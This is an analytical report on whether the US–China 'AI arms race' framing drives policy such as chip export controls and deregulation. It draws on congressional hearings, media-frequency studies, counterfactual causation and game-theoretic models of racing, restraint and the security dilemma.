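# Does the AI arms race framing drive the policy decisions made under it?

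## The AI arms race framing and the decisions attributed to it

Race framing means describing artificial intelligence (AI) development as a contest that one side must win, usually between the United States and China. The arms race framing is the military version, in which the prize is superiority in war. American officials have cited the race as their reason for limiting chip exports and opposing new regulation, and their critics blame the framing for many of the same decisions. Both groups assume that the framing has a large effect on policy, but this is harder to show than it seems.

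A dispute from January 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Two members of Congress both wanted America to lead in AI, but they disagreed about whether selling advanced chips to China would help. The Trump administration had just issued rules that let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to China. The next day, two House committees held hearings on how America could win the AI race. According to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026), Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, cited an "overwhelming consensus" in both parties that the United States must lead, and concluded that the sales gave the lead away. At the other hearing, Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, welcomed the sales because American technology would then "continue to be the standard".

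A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill requiring licences for such exports, and McCormick cast one of the two votes against it (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). In November, Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips* that almost every US lawmaker opposed the sales. But the White House had allowed them, and it had named its AI strategy "Winning the Race".

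### What a framing is

A framing is a description of a situation that selects what the problem is, who is responsible and which responses make sense. Communication researchers often start from a 1993 definition by Robert Entman, who stressed that a speaker selects some aspects of reality and makes them prominent, which also suggests a diagnosis and a remedy. In the race framing, the problem is that China might get ahead, and responsibility lies with China and with anyone in the United States who slows American developers down. The sensible responses are to speed up American development or hold China back. Someone who described AI mainly as a source of accidents would hold the developers responsible and see testing as the obvious response.

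A framing is different from the facts it draws on. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model trained on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced specifications that Nvidia could sell in China under US export controls. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compared how US government documents, Chinese state media and users of two online forums discussed the model. American officials took the use of the H800 as evidence that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, took it as evidence that they had failed. Liu and Widder conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". The comparison does not support that conclusion, because two governments can describe a competition in incompatible ways and still be competing. In this report, "the rivalry" means the actual competition, including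 each side's capabilities, intentions and payoffs, as distinct from descriptions of it.

A speaker can use a framing without its usual metaphor. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) treats metaphor as one of several rhetorical devices that carry a frame, alongside word choice and examples. Senator Tim Scott told a hearing in June 2026 that the country "cannot afford to let China or any other adversary gain a technological edge", according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing*. His sentence expresses the whole framing without mentioning a race. A text can also use the metaphor to reject the framing, as a 2019 *Foreign Policy* article did with the title "Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race". Anyone who counts framings by searching for words will therefore miss statements like Scott's and may include texts that criticize the framing.

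A policy is a decision with identifiable effects, such as a licence rule or a bill that dies in committee. People use a framing to argue for policies, sometimes for several that conflict. Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, opened his testimony against the H200 sales with a passage on denying adversaries advanced computing power, then told the committee he had copied it verbatim from the Trump administration.

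### Three contests with one name

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "race", which people use for at least three contests.

One version of the framing is a military arms race, in which two states build up forces against each other and any gain for one is a loss for the other. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had this in mind when he said that AI dominance can decide "who sees first, who decides first, and who strikes first". In the committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), he compares chip exports to sales of fighter jets and missiles, which his committee already reviews. If chips are close to weapons, as this comparison suggests, it makes no sense to sell them to the adversary.

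Another is a contest for economic leadership in market share, technical standards and growth. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing* refers to US leadership "in the global AI marketplace". A country wins this contest by selling, so McCormick's remark makes sense here. Both countries can also grow richer at once, which has no counterpart in the military contest.

Companies are also competing with each other to build the most capable system. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper distinguishes this contest from the race between the superpowers and estimates that it involves about five companies, "perhaps just two" and at most a dozen. Several of the leading companies are American, so a company that slows down to test its systems risks losing ground to a domestic competitor, and it would still face that risk if the United States won the race with China.

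Politicians switch between these meanings, often within a sentence. Mast, for example, called winning the race key to "national security and our economic security". Even people who share the framing and mean the same contest by it can disagree about selling chips to China, because part of the dispute is over how Huawei would respond. The administration held that sales would discourage Huawei and other Chinese firms from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, called this a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

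### From China's 2017 plan to "Winning the Race"

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. *Wired* ran the headline "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race" in August 2017, and the *Wall Street Journal* ran "The New Arms Race in AI" in March 2018. Objections followed within weeks of the second headline, and by 2019 specialists were publishing articles against the phrase "arms race". In 2021, however, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, concluded that the United States "must win the AI competition". In 2022 the Biden administration imposed the first restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

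The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, wrote in 2025 that people acting for the industry had cited a US–China arms race to oppose domestic regulation since the mid-2010s. Its examples are a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. More recently, it says, the same argument has been used to support export controls, as well as government action on the industry's behalf such as subsidies and direct investment.

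Both uses appeared together in 2025. An executive order in January made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Days later Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling DeepSeek's model AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. The Republican senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Michael Kratsios (2026), in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, presented it to Congress as a strategy to maintain global leadership, built on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Opponents of the plan accepted its premise. In *Transcript* (Lima-Strong,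 2026), Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, attacked the administration's campaign against state AI laws and its purchases of company shares, then said that America "can and must lead" in AI.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attributes much of this policy to the arms race framing. It argues that the framing constrains regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. Its evidence includes the Cruz quotation, and AI Now makes a similar case. This evidence shows that politicians and lobbyists used the argument while decisions were pending, but not that any of those bills would have passed without the argument about China.

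The decisions on the list also affect companies in opposite ways. Lighter regulation frees them, while export controls restrict them, and AI Now itself notes that the controls left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. If people cite the same framing for both, something else has to explain why a government chooses to restrict in one case and deregulate in another. The framing may still affect policy earlier, by keeping some options from being considered at all. Meeks and McCormick argued about how to stay ahead, not about whether staying ahead should be the aim.

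### How common the framing is

The best-known counts of the race framing come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and are now dated. In its first study, CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* for a "competition" frame, defined as any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, military or not. It also recorded whether each writer used the frame to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change, or to criticise the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose. The Americans whom the articles most often linked with the motivational use came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense, so they were among the people who make the decisions or gain from them.

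In a much larger follow-up, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) started with 7.9 million articles that 325 US news sources published between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. They searched these for terms such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "rivalry" and "strategic advantage" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, and ran comparable searches for three other frames.

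| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work (AI replaces human labour) | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush (AI creates vast wealth) | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots (weapons that choose their own targets) | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was by far the most common of the four frames, but more than 95 percent of the articles used none of them. Many of those articles were plain financial reporting.

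The 1.3 percent could be too low, because a 20-character window is narrow and would miss a sentence like Senator Scott's. It could also be too high, because words like "battle" and "competition" also describe ordinary business rivalry. PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases, accounts for 380 of the 1,702 uses, and adding two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, brings the total to 509, or 30 percent. AI companies made up 36 percent of the organisations named in articles with the competition frame, while foreign governments made up 1.4 percent. A good part of what the study counted is therefore competition between companies, or marketing.

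Both studies found that the frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan. So the plan cannot have started the framing, at least in these outlets, though it may have given it a specific opponent. Imbrie and colleagues tentatively suggest that a hardening among foreign policy writers before 2015 later spread to general audiences, but only the order of events supports this.

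The counts stop in 2020, before ChatGPT, the chip controls and DeepSeek, and later research measures other things. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed 300,000 words from politicians, officials, companies, advocates, academics and members of the public in the EU, the UK and the US. A frame he calls "Journey-Race" was one of the four dominant frames, and industry speakers used it far more consistently than advocates or academics did. His study describes how these groups talk about AI, so it can't update the earlier figures for the share of news coverage. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) covers news across world regions and finds that North American stories stress caution more than innovation or collaboration. But the study infers the moral of each story, and a cautionary story may be about losing to China or about a chatbot that harms children, so this finding doesn't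 show how common the race framing is.

Press coverage is a weak guide to whether the arms race framing drives policy, because a framing that newspapers rarely use could still be universal in policymakers' discussions.

### Rhetoric as a risk of its own

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, gave an early and influential warning about this language. Writing in November 2017, four months after China's plan, they did not claim that the race was imaginary, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states were announcing national ambitions. Their contribution was to assess the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. These risks include incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI, ones that might encourage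 collaboration.

The reasoning behind the warning is that a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race, whether or not the belief is true, and its own acceleration then gives the rival the same reason. CSET's researchers repeated the worry when they wrote that perceptions of an arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety. Liu and Widder describe a similar loop involving money and hardware, in which officials cite the race to authorise spending and restrictions, and other officials then cite the results as proof of the race. These accounts do not measure how strong the effect is, but they do mean that the framing and the rivalry can reinforce each other. Evidence of real competition in 2026 therefore would not show that the talk of competition in 2017 was harmless.

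Suppose a legislature abandons a bill requiring safety tests for advanced AI, and its leaders say China is the reason. A speech like Cruz's would fit any of four explanations.

- The rivalry forces the decision. Chinese developers are so close behind that almost any government in this position would drop the bill, whatever words its members used.
- The framing forces it. The competition left room for safety tests, but once everyone spoke of a race to be won, a vote for the bill looked like a vote to lose, and it could no longer pass.
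- The framing shapes it. Talk of a race made the bill's failure more likely, or brought it on sooner, while other outcomes stayed possible.
- The framing excuses it. The leaders would have dropped the bill anyway, perhaps because companies had lobbied against it or because they dislike regulation, and China gave them a reason they could state in public.

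## What it means for a framing to force, shape or excuse a decision

Each of these explanations implies something different about what the same legislature would have done without the talk of a race. The comparison keeps the Chinese developers, the lobbyists and the members' dislike of regulation as they were, and changes only how people describe the situation. The bill would still die if the rivalry or the lobbying was the real reason, but it would have a better chance if the framing was. The explanations are therefore counterfactual claims about what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. They differ mostly in two probabilities: that of the decision with the framing in place, and that of the decision without it. The numbers in this table are invented.

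| Explanation | Probability that the bill dies, with the framing | Probability that it dies, without the framing |
|---|---|---|
| The rivalry forces the decision | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The framing forces it | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| The framing shapes it | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The framing excuses it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A framing forces a decision if it makes that decision nearly certain and policymakers would probably have decided differently without it. It shapes a decision if it changes the decision's probability, timing or form but leaves other decisions open.

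Where the two probabilities are equal, the framing made no difference, but the comparison doesn't show what did. If the companies' lobbying had been strong enough, both probabilities in the row for an excuse would also be 0.95. Separating the effect of the rivalry from that of the lobbying requires another counterfactual, one that keeps the framing and the lobbyists but removes the Chinese competition. How likely the decision would be in that case depends on what each side stands to gain and what it believes about the other.

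Judging what would have happened without the framing also requires a rule for imagining its absence. David Lewis, the philosopher whose 1973 theory made counterfactual accounts of causation popular, held the past fixed until just before the supposed change and then let events run on from there. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, revised 2024) explains, he excluded "backtracking", which means inferring a different past from the supposed change. An example of backtracking is to reason that legislators would have stopped talking about a race only if China had been far behind, and that with China far behind they would have passed the bill. This reasoning credits the framing with an effect of the rivalry.

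### Needed and enough

People ask whether a past decision would have been made without the framing, and whether the framing was enough to cause it. In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a separate measure for each question.

- The probability of necessity is the probability that the decision would not have happened without the framing, given that the framing and the decision both occurred.
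- The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the framing would have produced the decision, given a case in which neither occurred.

In general, nobody can work out these quantities from frequencies alone, because each describes what the same legislature would have done in circumstances it never faced. Under two assumptions, though, they follow from the probabilities in the table:

necessity = (P with framing − P without framing) / P with framing

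sufficiency = (P with framing − P without framing) / (1 − P without framing)

One assumption is that there is no confounding, meaning legislatures that adopt the framing are not already more or less likely to drop the bill for other reasons. The other is that the framing never causes a legislature to keep a bill it would otherwise have dropped.

Suppose a legislature drops a bill with probability 0.9 under the framing and 0.6 without it. Of 100 imaginary legislatures that fit these probabilities, 60 drop the bill either way, 30 drop it only under the framing, and 10 keep it either way. Necessity is 0.33, because only 30 of the 90 that drop the bill under the framing would have kept it otherwise. Sufficiency is 0.75, because introducing the framing would lead 30 of the 40 that keep the bill without it to drop it. The framing was usually enough to stop the bill, but it usually wasn't needed.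 By the definitions above, it shaped the decision but did not force it, since the bill would probably have been dropped anyway. In the table's row for a framing that forces a decision, both measures are high, at 0.79 and 0.94.

A cause can also be very unlikely to produce an outcome in general, yet have a substantial chance of having been decisive in a case where the outcome occurred. Pearl uses data on childhood leukaemia in southern Utah, where fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada exposed some children to much more radiation than others. Thirty of 69,160 children with high exposure died of leukaemia, compared with 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. On the same two assumptions, there is about a 37.5 percent chance that a child who died after high exposure would have survived without it, but less than a 2 in 10,000 chance that high exposure would have killed a child who survived with low exposure.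 Similarly, dozens of legislatures might hear the argument about China and still pass their safety bills, while the argument could have been decisive in the one legislature that didn't. Showing that the framing had no effect in many places therefore doesn't settle what it did in a particular one.

The assumption that the framing never prevents the decision is doubtful for the AI race. Meeks and McCormick drew opposite conclusions about chip exports from the race framing, so it may push some politicians towards a restriction and others away. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), Tian and Pearl showed that if one drops this assumption but keeps the one about confounding, the single values become lower limits. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, necessity lies between 0.33 and 0.44, and sufficiency between 0.75 and 1. At the upper values, ten of the hundred legislatures would drop the bill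 only if nobody mentioned a race, forty only if somebody did, and fifty in either case. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) started from the same definitions and used partial knowledge of the causal structure to narrow such ranges.

For some decisions the loss is much greater. Pearl describes someone who bets on heads, without seeing the coin, and wins. The choice of heads was necessary for the win, because the coin landed heads and a bet on tails would have lost. Comparing probabilities misses this, because either bet had a 0.5 chance of winning. The table's row for an excuse has the same numbers. They would result if the framing did nothing, but also if it killed the bill in half of all legislatures and rescued it in the other half. Without the assumption that the framing never prevents the decision, the probability of necessity in that row could be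 anything from 0 to 1. When both probabilities are 0.95, it can't exceed about 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 are therefore weak evidence that a framing was only an excuse, unless there is reason to think it pushed everyone the same way.

### How finely to describe the decision

The same framing can force a decision under one description and have no effect on it under another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the race framing raises the probability that a government changes its chip export rules from 0.2 to 0.95. Suppose also that a government that changes the rules is equally likely to tighten or loosen them, with or without the race framing.

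The framing forced the decision if the decision is defined as "do something about China and chips". If it is defined as "tighten the rules", its probability is 0.475 with the framing and 0.1 without. On the two assumptions above, necessity is still 0.79, but sufficiency falls from 0.94 to 0.42 because half of the governments that act loosen them instead. The framing does not explain why a government that had resolved to act chose to tighten the rules. It could therefore have forced Washington to act and still left open whether to ban or sell chips.

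The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt makes a similar point about the Cold War in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999). What counts as its cause depends on whether one asks why it stayed cold, why it was with the Soviets and not the English, why it broke out when it did, or why it broke out at all. The yes-or-no measures are too coarse for decisions with several possible outcomes, and *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends them to causes and effects with more than two values.

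The framing needs an equally exact description, because legislators who stop talking about a race will describe AI in some other way. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer treats every causal claim as a double contrast, in which one thing rather than another caused one outcome rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a woman who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill from an allergy. Stealing the cake rather than leaving without it made her ill, but stealing it rather than buying it did not.

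Describing AI as a race rather than a source of accidents might explain why a legislature dropped its safety tests. It can't explain why Meeks and McCormick disagreed about chips, since both described a race. The difference between describing a military race and a commercial one might explain their disagreement.

A framing that nearly everyone in Congress accepts could be necessary for many decisions and still be a poor explanation of why one bill passed and another failed. Pearl illustrates the problem with oxygen, which would count as an explanation of every house fire if necessity were the only test.

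A framing can also affect when a decision is made. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay, but not that it caused the fire. Similarly, a committee that was going to kill the bill in March might kill it in January because of a speech about China. The speech would have shaped the decision by bringing it forward, even though the probability that the bill dies this year would be the same without it. The description of the decision has to include a date to capture such effects.

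### Two causes, closed options and late adoption

Some decisions have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose lobbying by companies would have been enough to defeat a bill, talk of an AI race would also have been enough, and the legislature heard both. Pearl's example is a firing squad of two accurate riflemen who shoot a prisoner on their captain's signal. Either shot is enough to kill him, so neither is necessary. Each shot therefore has a probability of sufficiency of 1 and a probability of necessity of 0.

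If lobbyists would have killed the bill anyway, the arms race framing excuses the decision under the definitions used here. That is true whether the framing convinced the members or convinced nobody. The two cases differ in their probability of sufficiency, because a framing that convinced nobody would not have killed the bill without the lobbyists.

In a harder version, one cause stops the other from acting. The lobbyists have a campaign ready but call it off when they see that the argument about China is already winning. Without the framing, they would have gone ahead and the bill would still have failed. Philosophers call this preemption, and the encyclopedia's example has two assassins, one of whom holds fire when he sees the other pull her trigger. One remedy is to assume that the second assassin doesn't fire, as in fact he didn't, and then ask what would have happened without the first.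 For the bill, that means supposing that nobody spoke of a race and that the lobbyists still didn't campaign. The bill would then have survived, so by this test the framing caused its defeat.

Philosophers still disagree about a general solution. Andreas and Guenther (2022) list overdetermination and preemption among the scenarios that trouble even sophisticated counterfactual accounts, and they propose a different test. In policy analysis, the choice of counterfactual depends on the purpose. A campaigner who wants to know whether different language would have saved the bill should assume the lobbyists would have acted, so the answer is no. To find out what actually defeated the bill, a historian should assume the lobbyists would still have done nothing.

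A framing can also remove one option without determining the choice among the rest. Suppose that without the race framing, a government would agree limits on AI with China with probability 0.6, ban chip sales with probability 0.2 and permit them with probability 0.2. Under the framing, the government won't consider an agreement, and the other two options rise to 0.5 each. The framing has forced the government to do without an agreement, since the probability of no agreement rises from 0.4 to 1. It has only shaped the ban, which rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Anyone who studies only the ban will see a government choosing freely between two policies and may conclude that the framing had little influence, because they miss its larger effect, which was to rule out an agreement before it could reach a vote.

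Finally, politicians may adopt a framing because they have already decided. This violates the assumption of no confounding and can make a pure excuse look like a powerful cause. Suppose that 50 of 100 legislatures drop their safety bills under pressure from companies. Forty of them then explain the decision by talking about a race with China, as do ten of the 50 that keep their bills. The bill therefore dies in 40 of the 50 legislatures that use the framing (a rate of 0.8) and in 10 of the 50 that don't (0.2). From these rates, the formula gives a probability of necessity of 0.75, but the true figure is zero because the legislatures used the framing only after they had decided.

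Tian and Pearl give a correction for confounding. It takes the rate at which legislatures dropped the bill without the framing (0.2), subtracts the rate at which they would have dropped it had nobody used the framing (0.5, because the companies would have got their way regardless), and divides the difference by the share of all legislatures that both used the framing and dropped the bill (0.4). This gives −0.75, which exactly cancels the apparent effect.

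But the correction requires that figure of 0.5, which has to come from an experiment or from evidence about the individual case, such as minutes that show when the leaders made up their minds. Counts of speeches and votes can't supply it. The date of the vote is a poor substitute for the date of the decision, because leaders often decide a bill's outcome in private weeks earlier. A speech given before the vote may therefore still have come after the decision.

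### Whether a framing can be a cause at all

Some scholars would object that these comparisons are confused, because a framing is part of what people are doing when they decide and so cannot cause it. The objection draws on Wendt's distinction between causal and constitutive explanation. For X to cause Y, Wendt says, X and Y must exist independently, X must come before Y, and Y would not have occurred without X. Constitutive relations meet only the last condition. Masters cannot exist without slaves, and treaties cannot be violated without a shared practice that defines promises, but nobody says that slaves cause masters. Constitutive relations explain what something is or how it is possible, rather than why it happened.

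A senator who votes against safety tests in order not to "hand the race to China" is doing something he could not do, or even intend, without the race framing. The framing therefore passes the counterfactual test, but for a reason that has nothing to do with causation. In the encyclopedia's example, nobody can write "Larry" without writing "rr", but writing "rr" doesn't cause anyone to write "Larry".

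The objection also casts doubt on estimates of how likely a decision would have been without the framing. Wendt argues that ideas give material facts their meaning, and the conflicting American and Chinese readings of DeepSeek's H800 chips are a good example. If the framing helps determine what officials think their interests are, an analyst cannot remove the framing from the analysis and assume those interests would stay the same.

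The best answer to the charge of confusion is to describe the decision in words that don't presuppose the framing. "The senator refused to hand the race to China" presupposes it, whereas "the bill failed in committee by three votes" does not. The bill's failure and the adoption of the framing are then separate events with separate dates, and it makes sense to ask whether one led to the other. Wendt accepts this kind of causal question, writing that norms are causes insofar as they regulate behaviour and that reasons are causes insofar as they motivate action. He objects to scholars who treat causal questions as the only ones worth asking. *Rethinking causal explanation in interpretive international studies* describes a growing field of scholars who seek causes while giving shared understandings a central place in their explanations.

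Lewis's rule answers much of the worry about interests because it holds fixed only what happened before the framing arrived. If officials came to see Chinese chips as a threat because of the framing, that belief is one of its effects, so it must also be removed when we ask what would have happened without the framing. Wendt explains the end of the Cold War in a similar way. He writes that the Soviet Union treated the conflict as a given for four decades, until its leaders concluded in the 1980s that their own aggressive policies had contributed to Western hostility. By acting on that idea, he argues, they ended the Cold War almost single-handedly. A critic could reply that economic strain would have driven them to the same retreat, which would make the new thinking an excuse. The critic and Wendt would disagree about what caused the retreat, but both assume that a change of ideas could have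 caused it.

The reply is strongest when the framing was adopted on a known date, as when the White House published its AI strategy under the title "Winning the Race" in July 2025. We can at least ask what the administration would have done differently that autumn if it had described the same aims in another way. But the wider race framing spread through newspapers, hearings and commissions over more than a decade. To imagine policy without it, we have to go back to before 2015, and so much else might have gone differently from that point that any probability for a decision in 2026 would be close to a guess.

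## When the rivalry itself forces the choice

The simplest reason to doubt that the framing matters is that anyone who holds back in a competition risks losses, whatever words they use. A government that lets a rival gain a large military lead may lose territory or have to accept the rival's demands, and a company that spends an extra six months on testing may lose its customers. If the losses are large enough, leaders will act as though they are in a race even if they never call it one.

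The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that military and economic competition limits which choices about technology can last, a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. His argument is a form of technological determinism, a family of claims that emphasise how far technology develops under its own momentum and shapes the societies that use it. It answers the usual objection to such claims, that people choose what to build and how to use it. Suppose ten states could adopt a new weapon and eight refuse, for good reasons. The two that adopt it grow stronger. The other eight then have to copy them or risk losing wars to them, and after a few decades nearly every surviving state has the weapon, even if no state believed it was in a race at the start.

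Dafoe attaches conditions to the claim, most prominently about the scale of analysis. Over decades and across many states, competition can push very different societies towards the same technologies. Within one government over a few months, officials usually have several options, and explanations that stress their ideas and interests can also be right. So it is plausible that every great power will have AI in its armed forces by 2050, but it doesn't follow that a legislature had to drop a safety bill this spring. The mechanism also requires an advantage large enough to decide conflicts. A safety test that delays a developer by two weeks may never affect who wins, in which case competition would not eliminate the countries that require the test.

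Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, apply similar reasoning to the spread of technology. They argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption to avoid attack or coercion by other countries. But they note that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad. By their argument, a government has a reason to adopt AI quickly, but much less reason to invent the best system first.

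The case for being first depends on a stronger premise, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. The doctrine concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its supporters expect that once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, whoever has the best systems will also improve them fastest, so a lead of a few months will grow. The leader could then design weapons and defences good enough to disable even a nuclear-armed rival, and could stop every other AI programme by threat or attack. Copying, which is how most states get their technology, would not let latecomers catch up.

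A government that accepted all this would race even if nobody called it an arms race. It would still be acting on a belief, since nobody has ever seen a lead of this kind. How much such beliefs matter depends on what each side stands to gain and lose.

### Two games

Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. The table gives invented payoffs for two versions of this situation. A higher number is a better outcome for that state.

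| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

The games differ only in whether racing alone is better or worse than mutual restraint.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if China restrains, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better whatever China does, and China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. The rivalry forces the choice in the sense that the United States would race whether a framing convinced every official in Washington that China was certain to race or certain not to.

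Even then, rivals that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain restraint, because each can withdraw its cooperation later. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact that needs no outside enforcer, in which the laggard stays out of one line of technology in exchange for some of the leader's discoveries in others. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

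In the assurance game, each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. If China restrains, the United States gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing. If China races, it gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing. Let p be the probability, in the eyes of American leaders, that China will race. Their expected payoffs are:

restraint = 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p

racing = 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p

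Restraint is better when 4 − 4p is greater than 3 − p, which is true when p is below 1/3.

At p = 0.2, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the leaders hold back. If a year of speeches and headlines about the race raises p to 0.5, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so the leaders race, although nothing about China has changed. In this idealised case, the framing causes the decision to race. A larger rise in p, from 0.5 to 0.95, would have no effect because the leaders would have raced anyway. The size of a change in belief is therefore a poor guide to its effect on decisions.

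The framing can also change how leaders see the payoffs. A state gains 1 by restraining when its rival restrains (4 − 3) and loses 2 by restraining when its rival races (2 − 0). The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the two, 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.33. Talk of a prize that goes to the winner makes racing alone look more attractive. If leaders come to value racing alone at 3.9 instead of 3, the threshold falls to about 0.05. If they value it above 4, they see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and no reassurance about China will stop them from racing. Officials who say that the rivalry leaves them no choice may be right about the payoffs as they see them, but the framing may have helped shape how they see them.

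Restraint is harder when there are more competitors. The Hoover Institution estimates that about five companies are competing to build the most capable system, which would give each four rivals. Suppose restraint is the losing choice if even one rival races, and each of the four independently has a 10 percent chance of racing. The chance that at least one races is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent, which is just over the threshold, so a company could decide to race even if it thought each rival was unlikely to.

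### The security dilemma

In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis used the assurance game to explain how states that want only security can end up in an arms race. The steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. The others respond with steps of their own, which the first state may read as evidence of hostility. Jervis's remedies correspond to the numbers in the table. States are more likely to hold back if they gain more from mutual restraint, lose less by restraining alone, gain less by racing alone, lose more in a mutual race, or grow more confident that the other side will do the same.

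Jervis added that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The distinction is hard to draw for AI, since the same data centre can train a model for drug discovery or for cyberattacks. Whether AI makes attack easier is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report fears that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, but also political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures would thwart even a superintelligence.

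A mistaken belief that a rival is racing can lead the rival to race. Suppose American and Chinese leaders each begin with p at 0.2, and both hold back. The race framing then takes hold in Washington, the American estimate rises to 0.5, and the United States starts to race. Chinese leaders see the new data centres and export bans, raise their own estimate well above 1/3, and race too. American officials can now point to the Chinese programme as proof that they were right, even though China was holding back when they made their decision and is racing partly because of it.

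This can happen even if nobody in Washington believes the speeches. Suppose a senator cites the race only as an excuse to oppose a safety bill he would oppose anyway. Chinese officials can't easily tell that it is an excuse. If they take him at his word, they will think the United States is more likely to race, so his speech can affect China's decisions even though the race didn't determine his vote. American officials who foresee this may expect China to race simply because China expects them to.

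Leaders can also misjudge how far a rival has got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that a state that overestimates its rival's capability may invest too much in performance and too little in safety. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped to drive the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build one, though the German effort turned out to be far behind. Better information would not always make such races safer, because states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically to win, even though they tend to compete less when they learn they are far apart.

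### When laggards cut corners

The two games treat racing as a single decision. In practice a state also decides how much risk to take and how long to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a contest in which two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period a state can deploy a version of the technology or wait to understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e, between 0 and 1, measures "enmity", or how bad it is to see the other side win. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1.

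The laggard's choice depends on the enmity between the two states and on how well its inferior technology works. If either is low, the laggard waits. The danger then rises if it catches up, because both states now have a reason to deploy. If both are high, the laggard deploys its technology before it knows how to make it safe, since waiting would probably mean losing. The leader may then take more risks itself, to end the contest before the laggard causes a disaster. In this case the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance more safely. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a comfortable lead, although people commonly assume that such a lead gives everyone time to be careful.

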